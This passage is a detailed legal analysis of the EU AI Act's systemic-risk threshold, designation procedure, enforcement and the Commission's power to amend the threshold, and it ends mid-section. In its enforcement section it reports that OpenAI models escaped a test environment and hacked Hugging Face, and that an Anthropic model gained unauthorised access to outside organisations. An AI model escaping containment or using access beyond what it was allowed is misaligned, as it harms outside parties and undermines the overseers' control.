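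Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, and the Commission also uses guidelines to define which models are general-purpose. Its indicative test is whether a model took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission proposed 10^22 in the consultation, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, and raised the figure tenfold in the final version. It did so because its examples below 10^23 were research models from non-commercial groups, which it didn't consider representative of the models the Act should cover. Models that do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or modelling the weather, are outside the rules however much compute they take.

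The Commission can thus change which models fall into the class without changing the 10^25 threshold in Article 51. How many providers this affects depends on how many models are near the threshold, and that number may be growing. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

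### Checking the figures

Providers count their own compute, so the Commission needs some way to tell whether they report it honestly. A provider might understate a model's compute or not declare a training run at all.

For declared models, Erben and colleagues recommend asking for both estimates and treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The Commission could also make its own estimate from the energy used in training, which the Act requires providers to document. It can already request this information, but the provider supplies all of it, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A tenfold gap is also a very coarse test. If Meta had used one of the methods to put Llama 3.1 405B at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, the figure would have been only about four times too low.

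Cloud companies could provide an independent check on developers that rent their chips. For billing and monitoring, they already record how many chips a customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. A regulator could use these records to work out the largest training run the customer could have carried out. The check is less useful if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, and a developer could get around it by splitting the work between several companies. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need other governments to cooperate. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud company for the records as proof of compliance.

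Undeclared runs are harder to find, because the Commission has no report to check. Erben and colleagues discuss several ways to look for them:

- Cloud companies could have to identify customers that rent very large amounts of compute, as banks must identify their customers under money-laundering rules. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, contained a basic version of this for foreign customers.
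- Regulators could keep a map of large computing clusters and their owners, based on public announcements, reports from owners and chip sales. As a last resort they could use satellite images or energy data.
- They could estimate a model's compute from its benchmark scores and investigate those that do unusually well for what their developers declare.
- Employees could report violations. The EU's whistleblower directive already protects people who report breaches of the Act.

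Under the Commission's rules, benchmark scores could make an honest provider look much like one that had under-reported its compute. A distilled model may perform far better than its declared compute suggests because its provider has legitimately left out the compute used to train the parent model.

A more reliable system might have chips record their own computation, but the technology doesn't exist yet, and it would need the cooperation of chipmakers and governments around the world. Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive checks are feasible without new laws or international agreements, and find it unclear whether the Act lets the EU demand data from cloud companies. The Commission's main advantage is that relatively few companies have access to clusters large enough for a run above 10^25 FLOP, so it knows which companies to ask.

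## How a model enters and leaves the regime

A provider may have to report how much compute it used to train a model. *Article 52* of the AI Act sets out the procedure for models that cross the compute threshold and for those that the European Commission designates.

### Notifying the Commission

The provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after its model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The deadline can therefore fall before training begins. Recital 112, which appears alongside the article in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, explains that developers plan large training runs and set aside the compute in advance, so they can know that a model will cross the threshold before training ends.

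If a company approves a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on 10 January and plans to start it in March, it has to notify by 24 January, because it knows from the day of approval that the model will cross the threshold. If a company plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides to extend it past 10^25, the two weeks start on the day of that decision.

The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which in practice means an estimate of its compute. If a provider fails to notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model in some other way, it may designate the model as a systemic-risk model and can fine the provider for the failure.

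The Commission might learn of such a model through its complaints channel or its whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on a model can complain if they think its provider has broken the duties in Articles 53 to 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

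A provider must submit "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, based on the model's specific characteristics, to rebut the classification. If the arguments don't meet that standard, the Commission must reject them and the model stays classified as a systemic-risk model. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

A provider just above the threshold can most obviously argue that its model is too weak to belong in the class. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 may be well behind the best general-purpose models. Article 52 doesn't mention this argument directly, but describes a model that meets the capability condition and still poses no systemic risk. However, Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them can't pose systemic risk in the Act's sense.

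If the Commission accepted this argument readily, rebuttals could partly substitute for a higher threshold by exempting models one at a time as the frontier advanced. But the word "exceptionally" suggests that the legislature didn't intend rebuttals for routine use. Each rebuttal also takes AI Office staff time and leaves the provider with extra duties until the Office finishes its review.

The timing is also awkward because Article 52 provides for arguments "with" the notification, which may be due before training starts. At that point the provider has no test results and can only forecast how capable the model will be. It could describe a narrow purpose or an inefficient method, but it couldn't yet show that the finished model had fallen short.

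### Designation and qualified alerts

The Commission can start a designation itself or in response to a qualified alert from the scientific panel. An alert may concern either a concrete risk or a model's classification.

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the panel must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain its reasons. After informing the AI Board, the Commission may then use its investigative powers to assess the matter.

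Article 52(4) refers only to alerts about a concrete risk, although the other ground for an alert concerns classification more directly. Article 51 refers to qualified alerts in general. The mismatch looks like a drafting error and should matter little in practice, because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the implementing rules. The panel has 60 members, so at least 31 must agree. Members serve renewable terms of 24 months, and no more than three may come from any one country, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. Most members work in academia.

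The Commission had planned to rely on alerts much earlier, during the year before its enforcement powers began, according to Bertuzzi's July 2025 article *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (2025). It believed that the AI Office could act on alerts from August 2025, although Future of Life Institute's *Article 90* gives August 2026 as the date the provision takes effect. The disagreement hardly mattered, because there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten of those twelve months. The Commission didn't announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

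### The criteria in Annex XIII

When it designates a model, the Commission must take account of seven criteria, listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy published by a firm that represents foreign AI developers in the EU:

| Point | Criterion | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | A simple measure of size |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | Size is easy to count, but quality takes judgement |
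| (c) | Training compute, in FLOP or as indicated by cost, time or energy use | The Commission can estimate compute when a provider doesn't disclose it |
| (d) | Types of input and output, with the state of the art for each | The Commission can compare an image model with other image models; "biological sequences" are an example |
| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including the range of tasks, ability to learn new ones, autonomy, scalability and access to tools | The most direct evidence of capability |
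| (f) | High impact on the internal market due to reach | The law presumes this if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | No figure |

None of the criteria is decisive on its own. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment", and the annex sets no weights or minimum scores for them. The Commission could designate a small model with unusual abilities, or a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that did as well in tests as models above the threshold.

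The figure of 10,000 business users is left over from the automatic trigger in the November 2023 draft. It now establishes only that a model has a high impact through its reach, which the Commission must still weigh against everything else. Whether a model meets the criterion also depends on how the company distributes it. A cloud company with 50,000 business customers might reach the figure on the day it adds a model to its catalogue, because the test is whether the model "has been made available" to them, which need not mean that they use it. A model that anyone can download without an account may have no registered users, however many companies run it.

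It is also unclear whether reach alone could justify a designation. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", but point (a) covers only capabilities. A provider designated mainly for its customer numbers could argue in court that no level of impact is "equivalent" to a capability.

The Commission could settle such questions in a delegated act amending the annex, but that wasn't among its priorities for 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February, in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, that an internal document de-prioritised rules on the designation criteria.

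### Who takes the decision

The AI Office receives notifications, talks to providers, gathers evidence and assesses models. The Commission then adopts the decision, using its exclusive power under Article 88.

A provider that wants to contest a designation must sue the Commission, generally within two months.

### The case of ESM3

No public designation yet shows how the Commission would apply the criteria. The most detailed worked example is *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, a conference paper published in May by Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026). ESM3 is a family of protein-design models made by the company EvolutionaryScale. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. It comes in versions with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download the smallest, but the larger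 two are available only through an online service with safety filters.

Qureshi and colleagues compare ESM3's abilities with a seven-step model of a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen. They judge that ESM3 could make four steps easier: design, building, learning from tests, and weaponisation. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that the seven steps simplify practical obstacles such as getting materials and laboratory access. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real-world risk.

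The paper's compute figure needs correcting before the legal test. It gives 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest model, trained on 771 billion tokens. The architecture-based formula gives a very different answer:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

The smallest model would have had to process its training data about 165 times to reach the paper's figure. For the 98-billion-parameter model, the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23 for one pass through the data, so it would need only a little over two passes. The figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the largest model.

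Only a general-purpose model can be designated. On the corrected figures, the downloadable model fails both parts of the Commission's indicative test, since it took less than 10^23 FLOP to train and doesn't generate human language. The largest model passes the compute part but fails the language part.

The argument that ESM3 is a general-purpose model anyway rests on the Act, which outranks the guidelines. Article 3(63) requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks, and doesn't mention language. Recital 98 treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on large amounts of data with self-supervision, as meeting that description. All three versions of ESM3 have more than a billion parameters. The model can also predict structures, generate new sequences and label a protein's functions. These are distinct tasks to a biologist, although someone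 outside the field might see them all as protein modelling.

Recital 99 supports the opposite view, since its examples of flexible models handle text, audio, images or video. The guidelines exclude models built specifically for physical systems. They focus on language because, in the Commission's view, no other modality gives a model such a wide range of capabilities. The guidelines allow case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could depart from them, but it would then have to explain in court why its published test didn't apply.

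If ESM3 did qualify, the Annex XIII criteria would give a mixed result for the largest version:

- Its compute is about a ninth of the threshold. It has about a quarter as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, and the 771 billion tokens are about a twentieth of Llama's training data.
- Its strongest point is the type of data it handles, since the annex mentions biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the legislature had biological risks in mind. The example could equally refer to a general model that also reads DNA or protein data, so it doesn't prove that a specialised model belongs in the class.
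- It was a leading model for protein design, but it has no broad autonomy or general ability to learn unrelated tasks.
- The paper makes no case based on its number of users.

The argument is weakest on high-impact capabilities. Qureshi and colleagues rely on the help ESM3 might give an attacker, but Article 3(64) defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced general-purpose models, not by how dangerous a model is. ESM3 may well beat those models at designing proteins yet be unable to do almost anything else they can. The Act doesn't specify whether excelling in one field is enough, so the Commission would have to decide.

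The risk and the compute also don't match. Only the small version is open for anyone to copy and modify, and it falls well below even the 10^23 figure. The legal case for including the large version in the class is stronger, but EvolutionaryScale already limits access to it.

Qureshi and colleagues concede that ESM3 doesn't currently seem to be meaningfully regulated by the Act. They regard designation as the easiest short-term remedy but would combine it with a revision of the guidelines, for example a test of generality within a specialised field. The Commission could revise the guidelines without Parliament or the Council. They also consider amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model that isn't general-purpose. That would address the problem more directly but would need a new law. The same gap affects other biological models that don't use human language, including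 AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

### Leaving the class and the public list

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation six months after the decision at the earliest. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation. The Commission must take the request into account but doesn't have to carry out a reassessment. If it does and keeps the designation, the provider must wait six months from that decision before asking again.

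Such a request could succeed simply because better models had appeared. The designation depends on the model being equivalent to the most advanced models, and one that was equivalent in March may no longer be a year later.

Article 52 has no matching procedure for models that enter by crossing the threshold. Their providers can present arguments when they notify, but the article doesn't give them a right to come back after six months with evidence that the frontier has moved. A designated model has a clearer way out than one that entered through the presumption, even if both have fallen equally far behind. For presumed models, raising the threshold would be the cleaner remedy.

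The Commission must also ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 gives no date for the first list. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published one, and its public pages show no designation and no accepted rebuttal. There may still be confidential rebuttals or decisions in preparation.

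Without the list, companies that build on a model can't check whether its provider has the extra duties, and researchers can't see whether the threshold covers the models it was meant to cover. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission also declined at a press briefing on 11 September to say which versions of the leading models were available in the EU.

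### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office dealt with providers for a year before it could compel them to do anything. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the tool the Office prefers to use first, with formal powers available if talks are not enough. Rules on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts proceedings that may end in a fine entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. They cover technical access to models, the choice of independent experts and a provider's right to see the file.

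The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office must therefore have a working view of which providers have such models, even without a public list.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, explained the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It didn't send these questions to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Separately, it asked more than 30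 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

Most of the attention since then has gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In another case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents the same day.

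By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Its spokesperson had said in September that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, but it has publicly confirmed only requests for information.

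In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, according to Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The EU's cybersecurity agency also provides support. Even with that help, about 40 people would be stretched if they had to evaluate several frontier models, investigate incidents and handle rebuttals for the tens of models that may soon cross the threshold.

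The Office therefore relies heavily on what providers declare. Providers count their own compute, decide when they have to notify, and run most of the tests on their own models. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and market withdrawals.

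Verification alone may not be enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that a safety report also contains decisions about what "safe" means, which test results count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The taxonomy would help the Office compare providers, though it would still depend on providers answering honestly.

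The Commission has some leverage over false declarations because it can evaluate a model itself and fine a provider that supplies incorrect or misleading information. Its *Call for participants* shows that it has also sought expert advice on placing evaluators inside companies. These tools work best when the Office already knows that a model exists.

### Models that stay inside the company

The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during testing, which raises the question of whether the regime applies to a model that its developer hasn't released. The 10^25 compute threshold doesn't settle this. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape.

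The case against coverage starts from the definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that Article 2(8) excludes these activities from the whole Act. Lawyers cited by Constantin think this research exemption puts testing outside the Act. Article 2(8) does keep "testing in real world conditions" within scope, but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and an escape from a closed test environment is hard to describe as a deliberate trial.

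Several other provisions support the argument for coverage. Providers must notify the Commission as soon as they know that a model will meet the condition, which can be before training starts, and Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development. The Commission also treats everything from the start of the main pre-training run as part of a model's life.

Under Recital 97, a company that builds a model into its own AI system and puts that system into service generally counts as having placed the model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that purely internal processes are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but that this exception doesn't cover systemic-risk models. A developer that uses its most capable model to write its own software might therefore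 have to meet all the duties. However, the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use in the EU, so the recital may not apply to a model that a company uses only in California.

How strong the Commission's position is depends on the model:

| Situation | For applying the duties | Against |
|---|---|---|
| A model already on the EU market causes harm in an internal test | The provider must assess risks from development as well as use | The tested version may differ from the released one |
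| A model causes harm in testing and is released later | The Commission counts training and development as part of the model's life | The model was still in the excluded research stage at the time |
| A developer uses a model internally and never releases it | Recital 97 denies systemic-risk models the internal-use exception | A recital can't extend the articles, and the use may be outside the EU |
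| A developer only tests a model and never releases it | The risk to outsiders may be just as serious | Both the definition and Article 2(8) exclude it |

Stan reports that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. If Sol was on the EU market at the time, the Commission can treat the attack as evidence of a risk that OpenAI already had a duty to manage, but in September the Commission declined to say which versions are available in the EU. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act, though a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

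The Commission can ask for information without settling the dispute, but a fine would probably force a court to rule on it. For a model that never leaves the laboratory, the text favours the developers. Changing the 10^25 figure wouldn't alter that, because the exclusion depends on whether a model has reached the market, regardless of compute.

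## The Commission's power to change the threshold, and its legal limits

Article 51(2) contains the 10^25 figure, and Article 51(3) gives the Commission the power to change it. The Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", and to supplement benchmarks and indicators. It must do so "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art", given developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission's consolidated text marks no change to Article 51(3) in the 2026 amendments.

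### The wording of Article 51(3)

The words "shall" and "when necessary" create a conditional duty. The Commission must change the figure once it no longer reflects the state of the art, even if it would rather not. But the Commission is the first to judge whether that point has come, and EU courts usually overturn such technical judgements only for an obvious error. The provision also sets no timetable for reviews. Suing the Commission for failing to act would be a separate kind of case.

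The condition also restricts the reasons the Commission can give for a change. With about 40 people working on AI safety and tens of models approaching the threshold, the AI Office has a practical motive for wanting a higher one. Under Article 51(3), neither staffing nor helping European developers compete is a ground for changing it. An act based on either reason would be open to challenge unless the Commission could also show that 10^25 no longer reflected the state of the art. Within that limit, the Commission may raise or lower the threshold.

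The reference to "paragraphs 1 and 2" is odd because only paragraph 2 contains a threshold. Paragraph 1 just describes the two routes into the class. The most likely explanation is that the wording was left over from the negotiations. The draft of 28 November 2023 had two figures that the Commission could update, 10^26 FLOP and 10,000 business users, and only a compute figure remains in the article. This is an inference, since the drafts don't explain the wording.

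The Commission could argue more boldly that the standard of high-impact capabilities in paragraph 1 is itself a "threshold" it may amend, but the argument would be weak. Article 3(64) defines that standard, and Article 51(3) gives the Commission no power to amend Article 3. *Limits to delegation under Article 290 TFEU* (Chamon, 2018) quotes the Commission's internal guidelines, which require the legislature to describe delegated powers "explicitly and precisely" and do not allow vague wording. A court would probably give Article 51(3)'s mention of paragraph 1 no effect.

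Article 52(4) separately allows, but does not require, the Commission to amend Annex XIII by specifying and updating the seven criteria for designation. Article 53(5) lets it set methods for measuring and calculating what providers must document, including training compute. The Commission could use that power to turn some of the counting rules that now exist only in guidelines into binding rules, at least for documentation.

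### From a draft to a binding act

*Article 97* sets out the procedure for all delegated acts under the AI Act. Suppose the Commission wants to raise the threshold to 10^26.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts chosen by each member state, under a 2016 agreement on law-making between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. According to Chamon (2021), in *The legal framework for delegated and implementing powers*, the Commission must give the experts enough time to study the draft, explain how it will take their views into account, and let them respond if it changes the draft. The experts can't block the act. When the Lisbon Treaty introduced delegated acts in 2009, the Commission wanted looser consultation, but national governments pressed for firmer rules. Chamon calls the result "comitology light", after the committees of national officials that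 control implementing acts.

The consultation of national experts can be brief. The European Commission sent out a draft act on transport funding on 8 June 2016 and met the national experts a week later, with experts from Parliament present. The minutes recorded how the Commission had considered the national experts' views.

The Commission then adopts the act and must notify both Parliament and the Council at the same time. They can then accept or reject the act as a whole, but they cannot amend it.

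The European Parliament and the Council have three months from the Commission's notice to object to a delegated act, and either can extend that period by another three months. The act enters into force only if neither objects in that time. It can enter into force earlier if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

Article 290 TFEU sets the majorities for an objection. Parliament needs a majority of all its members, 361 out of 720, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against the objection. The Council needs a qualified majority. Because it isn't voting on a Commission proposal, the stricter version applies, which requires at least 72% of the governments (20 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy, which opposed the tiered rules in 2023, have close to half of that population. If all three supported a higher threshold,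 the Council couldn't reach the 65% needed to object.

Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, by the same majorities. Revocation takes effect the day after the decision is published in the EU's Official Journal, or on a later date named in the decision, and doesn't undo acts already in force. If Parliament revoked the power after the threshold had risen to 10^26, the new figure would stay in the law, and only a new regulation could restore the old one. By late 2020 neither institution had ever revoked a delegation under any EU law, and together they had objected to 15 delegated acts, by Chamon's count.

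The Commission's power under Article 51(3) lasts for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use at least nine months before the term ends, by about 1 November 2028. The power renews automatically for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end, by about 1 May 2029. The 2026 amendments added two new delegated powers to Article 97, with a term starting on 27 July 2026, but did not restart the term for Article 51(3).

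### Amending the Act and supplementing it

Article 290 TFEU lets the legislature give the Commission power to amend or supplement the "non-essential elements" of a law. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Delegated acts*, the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of that power. The difference between amending and supplementing seemed minor until 2016.

In 2016 the Court of Justice decided case C-286/14, *Parliament v Commission*, about a 2013 regulation on EU funding for transport and other networks. The regulation let the Commission adopt delegated acts "detailing" the priorities for transport funding. In January 2014 the Commission did this by adding text to an annex of the regulation. Parliament sued, arguing that the Commission had no power to change the regulation's own text.

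The Court agreed. A power to amend lets the Commission change or delete non-essential parts of a law. A power to supplement only lets it fill in details that the legislature left open, and it must comply with everything the legislature wrote. It must also put those details in a separate act, so that readers can tell which institution wrote them. The verb "detail" did not create a third kind of power, and the Commission wasn't free to choose between the other two. The Court annulled the act, and the Commission replaced it with a separate regulation whose recitals record the annulment.

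Under Article 51(3), the Commission may *amend* the thresholds, so it can replace "10^25" in Article 51(2) with another number. It may only *supplement* benchmarks and indicators, so a list of capability tests would have to go in a separate regulation consistent with the rest of Article 51. Under Article 52(4), it can amend parts of Annex XIII directly.

In the 2023 negotiations, the Council presidency wanted the Commission to update the figures by implementing act. Under the case law, however, an implementing act can't change the text of a law. As Chamon notes, the legislature has to use a delegated act to give the Commission that power. An implementing act was therefore probably never a legal way to update a number written into the article itself.

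### Essential elements

A delegated act may not change the "essential elements" of a law, even if the enabling clause allows it. The leading case is *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10), on border patrols at sea, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2012).

The EU's border code required national guards to watch the external borders and allowed "additional measures" on surveillance without new legislation. In 2010 the Council used that power to adopt rules for joint patrols coordinated by Frontex, the EU's border agency. Guards could stop, search and seize ships, apprehend the people on board and take them to a country outside the EU. A second set of rules covered rescue at sea and where to land the people rescued. Parliament argued that such rules needed legislation.

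The Court annulled all of them. It held that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. The guards' new powers met this test because defining them required weighing conflicting interests, and because they could seriously interfere with the rights of the people on the ships. The Court also held that deciding which parts of a law are essential must be based on objective factors that judges can review, taking account of the field in question. It rejected the Council's argument that the legislature decides this for itself.

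The Council had called the rescue rules "non-binding guidelines", but the Court treated them as binding because every patrol plan had to include them and participants had to follow the plan. The Commission's guidelines on counting compute differ because no legal act obliges providers to follow them. If the Commission fined a provider simply for departing from the guidelines, though, the provider could use the border case to argue that they had become binding in practice.

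The test is hard to apply in advance. Chamon sums up the 2012 reasoning as "What is essential is political and what is political is essential". Later cases give more guidance. In 2015 the Court let the Council draw up the list of foreign countries with which Europol, the EU's police agency, could cooperate. Although cooperation meant sharing personal data, which affects fundamental rights, the legislature had set sufficiently clear limits on how the Council could use the power.

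In case C-696/15 P, *Czech Republic v Commission* (2017), the Commission had power to write specifications for systems that send data to road users. It used this power to require every member state to set up an independent body to check that operators complied. The Czech government objected that the directive didn't mention such bodies. The Court of Justice asked separately whether the requirement fell within the objectives, content and scope of the delegated power, and whether it touched an essential element. The EU's lower court, the General Court, had treated a yes to the first question as settling the second. The Czech government lost on the first because the directive allowed organisational rules, and on the second because the bodies could only collect information and write reports. Chamon suggests that if the Commission had given the bodies power to search premises and impose fines,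 the requirement might still have fallen within the delegated power, but it would have needed legislation.

The vacuum cleaner maker Dyson won a related point in the same year. A directive required energy labels to show consumption "during use", and the Commission adopted a method that allowed tests with empty dust containers because it considered tests with dust not yet reliable. The General Court deferred to the Commission's broad discretion. The Court of Justice held that this discretion covers choices within a delegated power, but that judges decide for themselves where the power ends.

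These cases leave open whether the 10^25 figure is itself an essential element. If it were, Parliament and the Council couldn't have delegated the power to change it. The figure may be essential because they fought over it and because it determines which companies have costly duties. There is also a loose precedent in a case about car emissions. After the "Dieselgate" scandal over cars that cheated in emissions tests, the Commission wrote a new testing method with a multiplier that in effect let cars exceed the limits set in legislation. In 2018 the General Court, in a case brought by Paris, Brussels and Madrid, held that those limits were essential elements. The Court of Justice set that ruling aside in 2022 because the cities had no right to sue, and it didn't decide whether the limits were essential.

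The argument that the figure is non-essential is stronger. In the emissions case, the Commission's job was to devise a test, and it indirectly changed the limit. Article 51(3), by contrast, expressly lets the Commission change the threshold and states a purpose for the change, much as the legislature had done with the power over Europol's list. The figure also creates only a presumption. The underlying standard, matching or exceeding the most advanced models, is in Article 3(64), which the Commission cannot amend. A challenger would also take a risk by relying on the essential-elements rule alone. Türk (2024), reviewing the fifteen years since the Lisbon Treaty, concludes that the Treaty's framework has not effectively constrained delegated rulemaking.

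### Four possible acts

The Commission has not yet amended the threshold, so no court has applied these rules to Article 51(3). The table gives the probable result for four possible acts and separates points settled by the treaty and case law from inferences.

| Delegated act | Probably lawful? | Settled | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the figure to 10^26 | Yes, with evidence | The Commission may change the number in the text | The number is a non-essential element |
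| Raise it to 10^30 | No | The purpose of the power binds the Commission | Where "too high" begins |
| Replace compute with a benchmark score | No, but it may add a benchmark | A power to supplement doesn't allow deletions | "Amend the thresholds" doesn't cover abolishing the compute test |
| Presume systemic risk from the number of users | No | An act must stay within the content and scope of the power | "Indicators" means indicators of capability |

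The most straightforward use of the power would be to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would then no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. But if it did have them, it would still meet the condition for a systemic-risk model in Article 51(1)(a), and the Commission could still designate it.

The negotiators agreed to let the Commission change the threshold, and Commission officials described 10^25 as a starting point within days of the deal. This weakens a possible objection to raising it to 10^26, which is that the negotiators had that figure before them in November 2023 and made a political choice to settle on 10^25. The Commission would still need evidence that the frontier had moved, such as estimates of the compute behind the best current models and test results for models between the two figures.

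A higher threshold for only some providers, such as European start-ups, would be much harder to defend. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not have given extra free emission allowances to companies facing "undue hardship", because this would have conflicted with an essential element of the law, the allocation of free allowances by uniform rules for each sector. Chamon thinks the Court went too far, because a carefully written hardship clause might have been compatible with the law. The Commission would have less discretion under Article 51, which sets a single threshold and lists technical developments, not company size, as the reason to change it.

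A threshold of 10^30 operations would be 100,000 times the present one. A million chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, would need about 32 years to reach it. Since no developer would cross such a threshold, it couldn't "reflect the state of the art", and the act would fail for the same basic reason as the one that tested vacuum cleaners with empty dust containers: it would no longer serve the purpose the legislature set. The Commission could reply that it would still be able to designate models one by one, but that is a weak answer because providers below the threshold generally don't have to notify anyone, so the Office would have to find every model itself.

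The cases in between are harder. If the best models had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^27 would also cover no models at first. The Commission could defend it as aimed at the next generation, as the Council presidency described its own plan in October 2023. Judges would probably accept that defence if the Commission could show that models of that size were months away. They would be less likely to accept it if no model reached the threshold for years.

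Replacing compute with a benchmark score would require adding a test and removing the compute presumption. The Commission can add a test through a separate delegated act specifying which tests and scores count, since Article 51(1)(a) refers to capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The effect could be large, because providers of models below the 10^25 compute threshold would then have an official way to tell whether they met point (a), and a duty to notify if they did.

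The tests would have to measure general ability, because Article 3(64) compares a model with the most advanced *general-purpose* models. A score on one narrow skill would be open to challenge.

For the second step, the Commission would have to rely on its power to amend. The Court's definition of amending includes repealing parts of a law, so the Commission could argue that it may repeal a threshold. However, the power exists so that "these thresholds" reflect the state of the art, which implies that they remain. The choice of compute over performance tests was also one of the main disputes of 2023, and Google opposed it. Abolishing the compute test would reopen that choice, which is much more likely than the figure to be an essential element. The Commission could largely avoid the problem by keeping the compute threshold and adding benchmarks.

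A trigger based on user numbers would bring back the presumption that the negotiators dropped in December 2023. A delegated act restoring it would have to treat the number of users as an "indicator" under Article 51(3). But the indicators in Article 51(1)(a) are ways of evaluating capabilities, and popularity isn't a capability. The best counter-argument is that the definition of systemic risk mentions the "reach" of models, but this is weak because the definition still ties the risk to high-impact capabilities.

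The Commission has more discretion under Article 52(4). It could change Annex XIII's figure of 10,000 business users or add one for registered end-users, which the annex lacks. Either change would make it easier to predict when the Commission is likely to designate a widely used model, though each designation would still need an individual decision.

### Who could go to court

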